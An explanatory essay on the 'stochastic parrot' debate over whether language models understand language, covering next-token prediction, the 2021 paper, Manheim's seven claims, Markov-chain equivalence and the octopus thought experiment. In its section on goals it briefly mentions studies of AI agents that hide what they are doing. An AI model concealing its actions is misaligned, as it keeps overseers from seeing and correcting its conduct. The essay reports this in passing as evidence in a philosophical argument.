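# Testable Descriptions of Language Model Behaviour and the "Stochastic Parrot" Debate

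## What language models do and where the phrase "stochastic parrot" came from

"Stochastic parrot" is a name for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and most people suppose that parrots repeat human speech without understanding it. The linguist Emily M. Bender coined the phrase for *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the risks of these models. It has since become shorthand for the view that chatbots don't understand the sentences they produce. Researchers disagree about whether that view is right, and some object that the label, whether or not it is true, does little to help predict what a model will do next.

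### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network (in effect a very large adjustable formula) that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. "Table" is usually one token, while a rare word may break into three or four. The chance of a whole text is the chance of its first token, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

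P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

So a program that can do the one small step can also score, or write, a whole page.

The idea is much older than neural networks. In slides for a lecture on medical uses, Bender begins with the n-gram models that Claude Shannon described in the 1940s, which are tables of relative frequencies. A trigram model counts how often each word follows a given pair of words. If "on the" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus (a collection of text) and "table" comes next 20 times, the estimated probability of "table" after "on the" is 0.02. Bender thinks "corpus model" would be a better name for all language models.

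Modern language models use a network design called the transformer, which keeps no such table. It computes probabilities from numerical settings called parameters, and it can take in thousands of preceding tokens, whereas an n-gram model, as Bender and colleagues point out, usually stops at five words or fewer. It can also give a sensible probability to a sentence that occurs nowhere in its training text, for which a raw count would be zero. People in this debate disagree about what the parameters contain that makes this possible.

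To write text, the program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This is called sampling, and it is the technical sense in which the output is "stochastic". For example, after "The kettle is on the", a model might give "stove" 60%, "table" 30% and "shelf" 10%. Operators can make this choice more or less random with a setting called temperature (T). The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the three probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token almost every time. A model that always gave the same answer would no longer be stochastic, but it would be just as much a parrot in the sense critics intend.

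### From base model to deployed system

Developers set the parameters in stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous quantity of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. In the kettle example, the penalty is 0.51 if the text continues with "stove" and 2.30 if it continues with "shelf". An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this an immense number of times. Nobody programs any grammar or facts into the network. It learns what it does about them because doing so lowers the penalty.

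The result is a base model, which continues documents. Bender and colleagues use the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Two researchers studying extremism had given it text about a Russian mercenary group, laid out as questions and answers. GPT-3 produced a confident biography of the group's leader, then added two more question-and-answer pairs that nobody had requested. A helpful assistant would have stopped after the biography, but GPT-3 was continuing a document, and a page that opens with several questions and answers will probably go on with more of them.

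Post-training makes a base model behave more like an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model still generates one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but those probabilities no longer estimate only how a typical document would continue, because the training has shifted them towards high-scoring replies.

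The public uses deployed systems, which combine a post-trained model with hidden instructions from the operator, tools such as web search, some form of memory, and filters on inputs and outputs. If a user asks about tomorrow's weather, the system may run a search, add the result to the prompt (the text the model receives), and have the model write an answer based on it. A correct forecast is then evidence about the whole system, and only partly about the model.

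"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase, defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings, and mostly discussed base models. It also considered larger systems that steer a model's output towards certain topics or styles, but held in a footnote that steering is different from an intention to communicate. Its proposed test was whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the output. No change to the training procedure would settle that question of responsibility.

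### The paper and its sentence

The paper asked whether anyone had given enough thought to the consequences of building ever larger language models. Its table of recent models lists Google's BERT, from 2019, with 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, and Switch-C, from 2021, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. In about two years, the number of parameters increased more than four-thousand-fold and the amount of text nearly fifty-fold. According to *Stochastic Parrots*, an article by Sánchez García and Gasser in the magazine *Science for the People*, the paper was submitted in October 2020 to a conference on fairness and accountability.

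*We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) described the paper before it was published, using a draft that Bender had given to MIT Technology Review. The article listed four main risks. The first was the electricity and money used in training, which benefits rich organisations while climate change harms poor communities first. The second was training text too vast to document, gathered from an internet where some groups write far more than others. The third was that the race for higher test scores was drawing effort away from smaller, better curated systems and from research into actual language understanding. The fourth was that readers take fluent text to be meaningful, so it can fool them, whether or not anyone intends it to. The paper's example of an unintended case was a machine translation error that led Israeli police to arrest a Palestinian man. Facebook's software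 had translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears in the discussion of this last risk, about halfway through the fourteen pages, in a passage on why people find machine text coherent. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that when two people talk, each has something to convey and keeps a rough model of what the other believes. Readers bring the same habits to machine text and imagine a speaker behind it. According to the paper, the text has no basis in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind, and could not have one, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Bender and Alexander Koller had argued at greater length in 2020 that form alone cannot teach meaning, using a story about an eavesdropping octopus. The passage goes on to define a language model as "a system for haphazardly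 stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine, but without any reference to meaning".

That sentence describes a language model as combining word forms from its training text haphazardly, according to probability, and without reference to meaning. The first part resembles an engineering summary, and an engineer might object only to "haphazardly". The claim that meaning plays no part belongs to the philosophy of language. From here on, "parrot description" refers to the core claim that a language model recombines word forms by probability, without reference to meaning.

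Bender has named two antecedents of "stochastic parrot", "randomized parrots", from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and "statistical parrot", from the philosopher Regina Rini. Rini (2020), in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of short essays by philosophers, imagined a time when people online would no longer bother to check whether they were talking to a human or to "an all-electronic statistical parrot". Her emphasis differed from Bender's, because she took GPT-3 to be an abstraction from what millions of people had written, so that "it is only us speaking" when it produces text. In the same collection, Justin Khoo came closer to Bender's later definition. He wrote that bots speak only in the sense that parrots do, because they have no intention to communicate and do not know what thoughts their symbols express.

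### How the phrase travelled

Google's objection to the paper may have made it known beyond its conference. According to *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), Google approved the paper, then withdrew approval and told its employees to remove their names. Weil reports that Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, refused and lost her job in December 2020 (Google's head of AI said she had threatened to resign), and that her co-lead Margaret Mitchell, who signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", lost hers in February 2021. The published version carries four names, and the slides for *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2021) credit three other contributors.

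Mainly specialists knew the phrase at first. In *Phrase*, an October 2022 message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2022) guessed that students of computational linguistics had probably heard it, and reported that Bender had confirmed coining it. ChatGPT came out the following month. Four days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender told Weil that she hears this reply all the time, and that people who make it lower their estimate of themselves to match what the model can do.

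By March 2023, DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), the web page for an event that the authors held, was advertising a hoodie and a sticker. Bender's page *Stochastic Parrots* lists press coverage in at least eight languages, including a *New Yorker* cartoon feature about whether the artist's toddler is a stochastic parrot. In January 2024, the American Dialect Society (2024) chose "stochastic parrot" over "ChatGPT" as the AI-related word of 2023, by 147 votes to 130 in a runoff.

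The wording changed as the phrase spread. The American Dialect Society defined it as a model that can write plausible text "without having any understanding". This definition leaves out the probabilities and the stitching, and it replaces "reference to meaning", a phrase about language, with "understanding", a word about minds. A *Wall Street Journal* column from the same month, which Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* quotes, carried a summary line about programs that are "just mimicking whatever they see". That is close to a claim about copying, which anyone could check against the training text, but it is hard to say how one would check that a model lacks understanding. In 2026, Bender was still explaining what she had meant.

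### The alternative: a description that a measurement could refute

Bender and colleagues themselves ask that people characterise claims about model abilities carefully. They also support their own claim, that language models do not understand language, with experiments. Researchers had altered test questions to remove accidental cues, which let them see whether a model's good scores had depended on the cues. An experiment of that sort yields something more specific than a label. The name for it here is a testable description, and it has four parts:

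1. the conditions: which model and version, with which sampling settings and what surrounding text;
2. the prompt feature: the one thing in the prompt that the experimenter varies;
3. the measured behaviour: what the experimenter counts in the output, and how;
4. the result that would count against the description, which the experimenter fixes before measuring.

For example, suppose a shop runs an assistant on a language model and puts its twenty pages of sales terms into every prompt. The terms give customers 17 days to return a kettle. A customer asks how long she has, and the assistant replies "30 days".

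According to the "stochastic parrot" description, the model produced this reply by using probability to string together words that often occur together in texts about returns, without reference to what the shop's terms mean.

A testable description might be that, with this version of the model at temperature 1 and the same terms and question, the assistant gives the right period less often when the sentence containing it is on page ten than when it is on page twenty. The test compares the share of correct replies in 200 runs for each position. A gap of less than ten percentage points would count against the description.

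The parrot description fits the wrong answer, but it would have fitted the right one too, since "17 days" would also have been a string of tokens drawn by probability. It therefore can't help the shop predict which answer the next customer will get. The testable description does help the shop decide where to put the sentence. However, it covers only one model and one kind of document, may fail when the developer ships an update, and doesn't explain why page ten should be worse. It also doesn't address the main concerns of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which in this case are whether anybody means "30 days" when the assistant writes it and who is accountable to the customer when it turns out to be false.

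Whether the two descriptions compete or answer different questions depends on what a speaker takes the parrot description to imply. Someone who uses it as a remark about meaning and responsibility can accept any result about page ten. But if someone concludes from it that a system with no access to meaning must fail wherever the statistics of words point away from the right answer, they are making a prediction that measurements could contradict.

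## The different claims made with the phrase, and which can be tested

Two of the paper's four authors explained in 2026 what the phrase is for. Bender, who coined it, wrote in *Stochastic Parrots* in May that it is a description or a metaphor. In her view it is neither an argument nor an empirical hypothesis, so nobody can disprove it or fairly criticize it as unfalsifiable.

Showing that a metaphor is literally false doesn't seem to refute it. If a driver calls her car a lemon, she isn't refuted by the fact that it isn't a fruit. But she also means that the car keeps breaking down, and a mechanic can check that. A description is even more open to refutation, because descriptions are true or false.

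The 2021 passage containing the phrase makes some descriptive claims, including that a language model's text does not rest on "any model of the world". Whether a network contains a model of the world seems testable, and some researchers have tried to test it, for instance by training a network on the moves of a board game and searching its internal activity for a representation of the board. Bender could object that a game board is too simple to count as a world, but she would then have to say what would count, and researchers could look for that instead.

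Margaret Mitchell published her own clarification in March 2026, under a title that denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. She says that "AI systems" do not count as stochastic parrots, which comes close to the distinction between a language model and the deployed system around it. She also defends the phrase as a guard against "anthropomorphic traps". People notice something human-like in the output, she writes, and then make assumptions about the mechanism, using words such as "thought" and "understanding" that people developed to describe other things. On her account, the phrase names the error of concluding that a model is intelligent because it is fluent and humans associate fluent language with intelligence. The warning is sound, but it leaves open whether there are better reasons to think a model is intelligent.

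One co-author has also explained that "parroting" means playing back smaller spans that are probable continuations, not whole texts. On that reading, a model could write a sentence nobody had written before and still be a parrot.

### Seven claims under one name

Other people use the phrase for claims that neither author may want to defend. In March 2026, the researcher David Manheim sorted those claims into seven in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* and assessed how well each holds up.

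| Manheim's name | What the claim asserts | At first | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Language models are Markov chains over tokens | never alive | dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Their apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching | wounded | ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | Their internal process is of the wrong type for reasoning | alive | ill or dead |
| Frozen-knowledge | They cannot genuinely update their beliefs | alive | dead |
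| Teleological | They pursue no genuine goals | alive | ill |
| Social-normative | They have no accountability or social role | alive | caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | They lack some non-computational ingredient | immortal but incorporeal | unkillable |

Manheim thinks that the 2021 paper combined the unreasoning, optimization-artifact and social-normative claims. People who make different claims can still form a "conflationary alliance", a term he borrows from Andrew Critch, in which everyone agrees on a slogan because it is ambiguous. One person may call models "just stochastic parrots" because she thinks they are simple machines, and another because nobody answers for what they produce. The two would recommend different policies, and different evidence would change their minds. A speaker can also switch from one claim to another when an opponent refutes the first. The journalist Jesse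 Singal, in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, praised Manheim's list because it gives critics something specific to dispute. They can deny that anyone holds a given version, or defend a version that Manheim rejects.

### Language models as Markov chains

The claim that large language models are Markovian could be revived. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. In a trigram model, for example, the state is the last two words. Manheim writes that large language models are not Markovian, because a Markov chain encodes how often tokens follow one another, while a transformer learns rich internal representations.

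By the standard definition he is mistaken. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved that any language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context is a Markov chain. The trick is to let the state be all the text that the model can take in at once. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the context holds up to n of them, the number of states is

V + V² + … + Vⁿ,

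which is roughly Vⁿ when V is large. Their smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context of three, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From "10" the chain can move only to "100" or "101". At "101" the context is full, so the oldest digit drops out and the chain moves to "010" or "011". Each of the 14 states therefore has two possible successors, and in a grid of all 196 pairs of states only 28 cells can be above zero.

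GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context of 2,048, which gives some 10⁹⁶²⁸ possible contexts, or states. Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about 10⁹⁶³² and the training text at 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. Even if each token in that text had followed a different full-length context, training would have covered only about one context in 10⁹⁶¹⁶. Most of the others are gibberish, so *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) counts only plausible contexts. It assumes that each token has a small number b of sensible successors, which gives about V × bⁿ⁻¹ states for a vocabulary of V tokens and a context of n tokens. Even with b = 2, GPT-3 would have around 10⁶²¹ states.

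The claim that a language model is a Markov chain is true but almost uninformative about what the model can do. No computer could store a table of probabilities for every possible context, so the network has to work them out by some rule, and the definition of a Markov chain leaves that rule open. A chess program that picks each move from the current position alone has the same property, whether it plays like a beginner or beats the world champion. Manheim thinks the Markovian claim could hold only for a model without meaningful internal states, but this doesn't follow, because a network may carry out any computation between receiving the context and giving its probabilities. He does have good reason to call a different claim dead, namely that a language model is a table of token frequencies.

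The equivalence does have consequences for very long outputs. Zekri and colleagues proved that the long-run frequencies of the chain's states don't depend on the prompt. In a tiny network that they trained on 40 binary digits, the prompt's influence disappeared after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 steps at temperature 2, but it remained after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

It is more useful to ask how far back in the text a model's predictions reach. A trigram model predicts each token from the two before it, so with GPT-3's vocabulary it would have to distinguish 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. With four tokens of context there would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences, more than ten million times the number of tokens in the training text, so nearly all the counts would be zero. If a language model worked from such counts, it would have to rely on short stretches of text, and it should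 go wrong wherever the decisive word lies further back.

Linguists use subject-verb agreement to test whether a model tracks grammatical structure or only nearby words. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the experimenter gives a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. A trigram model, which uses only the previous two words, would presumably give "is" the higher probability, while a model that tracks the subject would give it to "are". Millière and Buckner report that modern language models do well on a wide range of such tests. They also describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were adjacent. The models still chose the right verb form in new sentences with many words between the two, which suggests that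 they don't need to have seen similar sentences in training.

Short-range statistics are therefore not enough, but "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" may not have claimed that they were. A commenter on Manheim's essay objected that the paper never called language models simple Markov chains. It describes "big steps" from n-gram models to word vectors to transformers, and the commenter took it to mean only that a pretrained model predicts a token from its context. That is correct for base models but incomplete for post-trained ones. Manheim can point to a 2025 book in which Bender and Alex Hanna call language models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete", which he finds nearly Markovian. However, "autocomplete" describes a task and doesn't limit how much context the program uses.

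### "It just predicts the next word"

The autocomplete remark is an example of a common argument. Someone correctly describes how a language model works, usually by saying that it just predicts the next word, and concludes that it cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. They say that people who argue this way overlook post-training and mistake a system's training objective for a complete description of what the system does.

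Suppose a training text reads "347 × 892 = 309,524". A network is penalized less in training if it gives a high probability to the tokens of 309,524 after the equals sign. It might do this because it has stored the product or because it has some procedure for multiplying. The phrase "just predicts the next word" fits both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. To find out which is true, an experimenter would have to try products that don't appear in the training text, or look inside the network.

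The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro makes a similar point about brains in *The Mimicry Trap*. Neurons only pass on electrochemical signals, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason. The comparison shows that the inference is invalid. It can't show that language models reason, because we have independent grounds for thinking that people reason, while whether models do is still in dispute.

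Facts about a mechanism can set limits on what a model can do if someone supplies the missing steps. Millière and Buckner mention complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires. It yields proofs that transformers under certain constraints cannot solve certain problems unless engineers change the architecture or the way the model generates its answer. Each proof specifies the problem and the conditions, so a model that solved the problem under those conditions would show that the proof contains an error.

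### Brittleness, frozen knowledge and reasoning

The optimization-artifact claim is, as Manheim says, the most clearly falsifiable of the seven. The claim is that training has produced a surface pattern that looks like competence, and that the model will stop looking competent on tasks unlike its training text. A model that keeps performing well on unfamiliar tasks counts against this claim.

The evidence is mixed, as Millière and Buckner show with tests of sentence structure. These tests use artificial languages, so experimenters can control exactly which structures appear in a network's training data. Standard transformers are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures. In a 2022 study, they failed almost completely on new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in the training set. Later researchers traced part of this failure to quirks in the notation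 required for the answers, and removing them improved performance significantly. Gilestro gives an example from research mathematics, in which a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini worked on 700 open conjectures from Paul Erdős's problem database. It produced apparently new solutions to five of them, which human mathematicians verified.

Five successes are enough to refute the claim that a model's competence always collapses outside familiar territory, so Manheim's "ill or dead" follows for that universal claim. They show little about how often competence collapses, or where. The narrower claim that a certain model is brittle on a certain kind of task has to be tested case by case. Manheim also observes that evolution optimised human brains, so a history of optimisation can't by itself disqualify a reasoner. I agree, but this addresses only the part of the claim about origins, not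 the part about brittleness.

According to the frozen-knowledge claim, a genuine reasoner updates its beliefs on new evidence, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed after training. If updating means changing one's answers in response to new information, the claim is easy to refute. When the kettle shop changes "17 days" to "21 days" in the prompt, its assistant can answer "21 days" with no change to any parameter. This ability to use information from the prompt is called in-context learning. Some critics reply that only a change in the parameters would be real updating. Manheim answers that newer research methods do change the parameters during use, which makes the limitation a matter of engineering. This refutes the claim that a language model could never update in that sense, but not the claim that a particular chatbot with fixed parameters doesn't. It is therefore too strong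 to call this reading "dead".

The unreasoning claim is harder to test because, on this view, a model may give the same answers as a reasoner and still lack the operations that make up reasoning, such as reflection or working out what would follow if a fact were different. Evidence can count against the claim only after its defender says which operation is missing. Manheim reports that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, for example, requires the explicit manipulation of symbols, with variables and rules, which researchers can look for in a network.

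Manheim's argument doesn't fully support his verdict. He relies partly on the models' increasingly robust generalisation, but that is evidence about outputs, and the claim is consistent with good outputs. He also cites studies of network internals. These are the right kind of evidence, but he would need to show which findings meet which requirements, and he doesn't. The verdict is better supported if reasoning means giving the right answers across suitably varied problems. The unreasoning claim is then close to the claim about brittleness, and the same experiments are relevant to both.

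### Goals, accountability, consciousness and grounding

Defenders of the teleological claim say that reasoning aims at something, and that a language model aims at nothing when it runs, even though its training minimised a penalty. If a system kept working towards the same result after an experimenter had blocked its usual route, and did so in settings where nobody had asked for that result, "it has no goals" would be a poor description of it. Manheim cites studies of this sort, including some on agents that hide what they are doing, and calls the claim "ill".

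The answer depends largely on which system one means, though. Gilestro holds that a base model has no goals of its own, that post-training and prompts impose goal-like behaviour on a chatbot, and that an agent with tools, memory and a planning loop comes closer to pursuing goals autonomously. Manheim's best examples concern agents, so they support his verdict much more clearly for agents than for base models. A critic may also insist that goals count only if they are the system's own, but experiments can't test whether a system has such goals unless the critic says how to recognise them.

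The social-normative claim is closest to the concerns of the 2021 paper. It holds that to reason, or to mean something, is partly to take part in a social practice in which people give reasons and answer for what they say. Better test scores can't refute it. Manheim rightly calls it "caged", because it concerns a model's status and so can't show that the model lacks a particular ability. The label "unkillable" is less apt, since a philosopher can still argue that accountability isn't part of meaning, and a society could decide to treat some artificial systems as answerable.

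The reader who defended the paper against the Markovian charge also distinguished two forms of the social claim. The descriptive form is linguists' proposal that understanding arises only between speakers who share a social setting. The reader thinks language models have provided evidence against it. The prescriptive form defines language use in a way that excludes models. The distinction is helpful, but the evidence against the descriptive form is weaker than the reader suggests. A model's success refutes that form only if the success amounts to understanding, which a defender of the social view would deny.

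The spiritual claim is that reasoning needs something non-computational, such as consciousness or a soul. Manheim points out that this has nothing to do with parroting or chance, and that serious critics of language models don't hold it. He is also right that no performance by a model could refute it. But he groups this claim with the view that models aren't conscious, and many people who hold that view believe consciousness is a physical process that brains have and present computers lack. A good scientific theory of consciousness could prove them wrong.

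None of the seven claims is specifically about grounding, a connection between words and the things outside language that they concern. The same reader named this as the main omission. Manheim mentions the problem in a footnote, as background to the 2021 paper, but a person can accept the claim about grounding and reject all seven of the others. She might think that a language model reasons well and still deny that "kettle", in its output, is about kettles. If she expects a system without senses to fail at some task, a success at that task is evidence against her claim. Otherwise, the dispute is over theories of reference, and the argument that text alone cannot teach meaning is part of that dispute. Gilestro lists grounding first among the strongest objections to machine intelligence and considers it unsettled.

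### What would change a sceptic's mind, and a believer's

Gilestro is mainly concerned with people who won't say what evidence they would accept. He describes a pattern he calls the mimicry trap, in which someone who is already sure that a certain kind of being cannot have some ability sees it behave as if it had that ability, and reclassifies the behaviour as imitation. His oldest example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston. In 1772 eighteen prominent citizens questioned her and attested that she had written her own poems. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, though according to Gilestro he pointed to no technical fault in her verse. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments about Wheatley and about language models, and that nothing in the debate over language models is comparable to the wrongs of slavery.

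He proposes seven tests, each of which amounts to a question for the sceptic:

1. Falsifiability: what evidence would change your mind?
2. Invisible absence: are you claiming that something unobservable is missing?
3. Ontological precedence: does your conclusion follow from what the thing is, whatever it does?
4. Consistency: would you apply the same standard to humans?
5. Goal-post: have you changed your criteria after a system met them?
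6. Mechanism: do you object to how it works, and not to what it does?
7. Contamination: do you treat learning from data as a disqualification?

Failing any one of the tests for falsifiability, invisible absence or ontological precedence is enough for the diagnosis. The remaining tests matter only when someone fails most or all of them, because a single complaint, such as one about training data, may be fair. Gilestro considers the parrot framing reasonable for systems like BERT and GPT-2, but he thinks people who still apply it to current systems fail several of the tests, including falsifiability.

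He condenses all this into a "concession test" for sceptics. If language models keep improving until they match or exceed human experts on new tasks, at what point would a sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? The answer must be operational, meaning that someone could run the test and measure the outcome. It must be consistent, so that a human or an animal that met the criterion would get the same credit. The sceptic must also fix it in advance and promise to change her verdict if a system meets it.

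Someone who believes that language models are brittle can easily say what result would change her mind. She might propose 200 problems written after the model's training ended, each with a second version in which only the names and numbers differ. She would give up her claim if the model's accuracy dropped no more than people's did from the first version to the second. That would be a testable description of the kind set out earlier, with a human comparison added.

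The test is less suited to definitions. Gilestro applies his diagnosis to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argues that language models lack intelligence because intelligence requires engaging with meanings and the models work only on the formal structure of text. Gilestro replies that no behaviour could count against this conclusion unless Floridi says what would show that a model does process meanings. That is a fair demand, because the claim that models work only on formal structure is about the models. But Floridi's claim about what intelligence requires is a definition, and he doesn't need to name an experiment that would refute it, just as a lawyer doesn't need to name one for the legal definition of a contract. The same applies to a speaker who stipulates that words have meaning only when somebody takes responsibility for them.

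She does have to be consistent. Toddlers and people who talk in their sleep are held responsible for very little, so she must either deny that their words mean anything or explain how they differ from a language model. She also can't draw predictions from her definition, so the kettle assistant's wrong reply is no more evidence for her view than a right one would be. Bender's statement of May 2026 has the same consequence. A metaphor doesn't need to pass the concession test, but then nobody can use it as a reason to expect that a model will fail.

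People who attribute understanding to models have concessions of their own to make. Gilestro's argument from probability shows why. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a system has some hidden essence of understanding change with the evidence as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | essence present) / P(evidence | essence absent)

If the essence makes no difference to anything observable, the fraction equals 1, and odds of 1 to 4 remain 1 to 4 after any number of experiments. Gilestro uses this argument against people who insist that the essence is missing, but it applies equally to people who insist that it is present. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly across a wide range of environments. Good performance is evidence of that capacity, but not of a "real" understanding beyond what the performance and the network's internals show.

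A believer must also say in advance which failures would make her withdraw the attribution, because failures are easy to explain away once they have happened. Gilestro raises the question near the end of his paper but names no such failure. Early language models, for example, often answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. Gilestro attributes this at least partly to tokens, since the model receives pieces of several letters and has no direct access to the letters themselves. He may well be right, and Millière and Buckner agree that a failure can have causes other than a missing ability. But if tokens are to blame, the same model should count correctly when the word is typed with spaces between its letters. If it still answers "two", its defenders need another explanation, and they should say in advance how they would test it.

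## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The phrase "without any reference to meaning" in the parrot passage rests on an argument that Bender had published a year earlier with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They were objecting to colleagues who wrote that models such as BERT "understand" or "comprehend" language. Their argument concerns what the training data contain, so it applies to networks of any size.

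### From form to meaning

Form, in Bender and Koller's terms, is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance. She may want somebody to open a window, or she may only want to be sociable. Meaning is a relation between expressions and intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. M contains the pair (e, i) whenever people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

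Listeners usually need more than the words to work out a speaker's intent. In one of the paper's examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The name refers to an emperor, but the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat. Bender and Koller therefore distinguish intent from conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the terms "speaker meaning" and "linguistic meaning" for the two. Conventional meaning must also connect language to something outside it, so that a sentence can be checked against the world or a model of the world.

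The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
3. Such data don't carry enough signal to show which expression goes with what.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller's first premise follows from their definition of meaning, and their second from their definition of a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. Their claim that text lacks the signal needed to learn meaning is a substantive one about learning, and they support it mainly with thought experiments.

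In the best-known thought experiment for this argument, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and poses as B. It handles small talk well, but then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote on similar occasions. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus has no useful answer.

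Bender and Koller also give two shorter thought experiments. In the first, someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asks it to run a program. In the second, someone trains a model on English text and unlabelled photographs, and then asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests ridiculous and say that this is the point, since nothing in the training data connects the code with its results or the words with the pictures.

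"Climbing towards NLU" also cites evidence about children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants who were learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a live speaker but not from television. This is good evidence that children need interaction to learn a language, but weaker evidence that the same is true of a learner that takes in far more words than any child could hear.

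### What the octopus was supposed to get wrong

Someone could accept this argument about meaning and still expect the octopus to fool A for ever. John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, assumes that such deception succeeds. A man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules, and nobody outside can tell. Bender and Koller make the opposite prediction about behaviour. They hold that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people keep coming up with new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

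They illustrated it with GPT-2, a 2019 model. When they gave it the bear problem, one completion was advice to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. Another included the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" and turned into a news report about a grizzly. They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

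The arithmetic prediction has failed. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill of DeepMind noted that the largest models could already solve complex quantitative problems, and any current chatbot will say that three plus five is eight. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that today's chatbots aren't pure language models, since developers also train them on images and scored answers, and their paper exempts systems that learn from data about how pieces of text relate in meaning. But this reply doesn't help much with the models of 2022, which Piantadosi and Hill describe as trained to predict words in internet text. The prediction probably failed because correct sums are so common in text, which therefore contains many of the relations between number words, whatever those words refer to.

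The bear is a weaker test of a language model than of the octopus, which had overheard only two people. A current chatbot gives the usual safety advice, such as not to run, and may suggest what to do with the sticks, but its training data included many pages about bears and probably Bender and Koller's paper as well. The catapult would be a better test because A had just invented it. To run that test today, an experimenter would have to describe a new device after the model's training ended and ask what happens when somebody changes one of the device's parts.

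Bender and Koller can't explain the improvement by the quantity of text, though, because they say that the octopus may listen for as long as it likes and that the amount of form makes no difference. If more text was enough to produce good advice about bears, then the octopus failed because it had heard too little, and its failure isn't evidence about form as such.

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes how linguists' earlier claims of this kind fared. In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that no statistical model could separate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order, since neither was likely ever to have occurred. As late as 2015, some linguists held that statistical methods couldn't tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from a similar but ungrammatical question unless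 someone built in formal structures. Neural language models have since learned a good deal about such constructions, which is a reason to be wary of claims about what text can never teach. But those earlier claims were about grammar, which Bender and Koller agree that models can learn at least in part. Futrell and Mahowald also cite work in which models handled a construction correctly without grasping what it implied.

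### What an ideal learner could get from text

Bender and Koller discuss a gap in their Java example. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program works. After "x = 3", for example, a programmer may write "assert x == 3". Most of these assertions are true, so the code on GitHub contains hints about what code does. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from them, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests.

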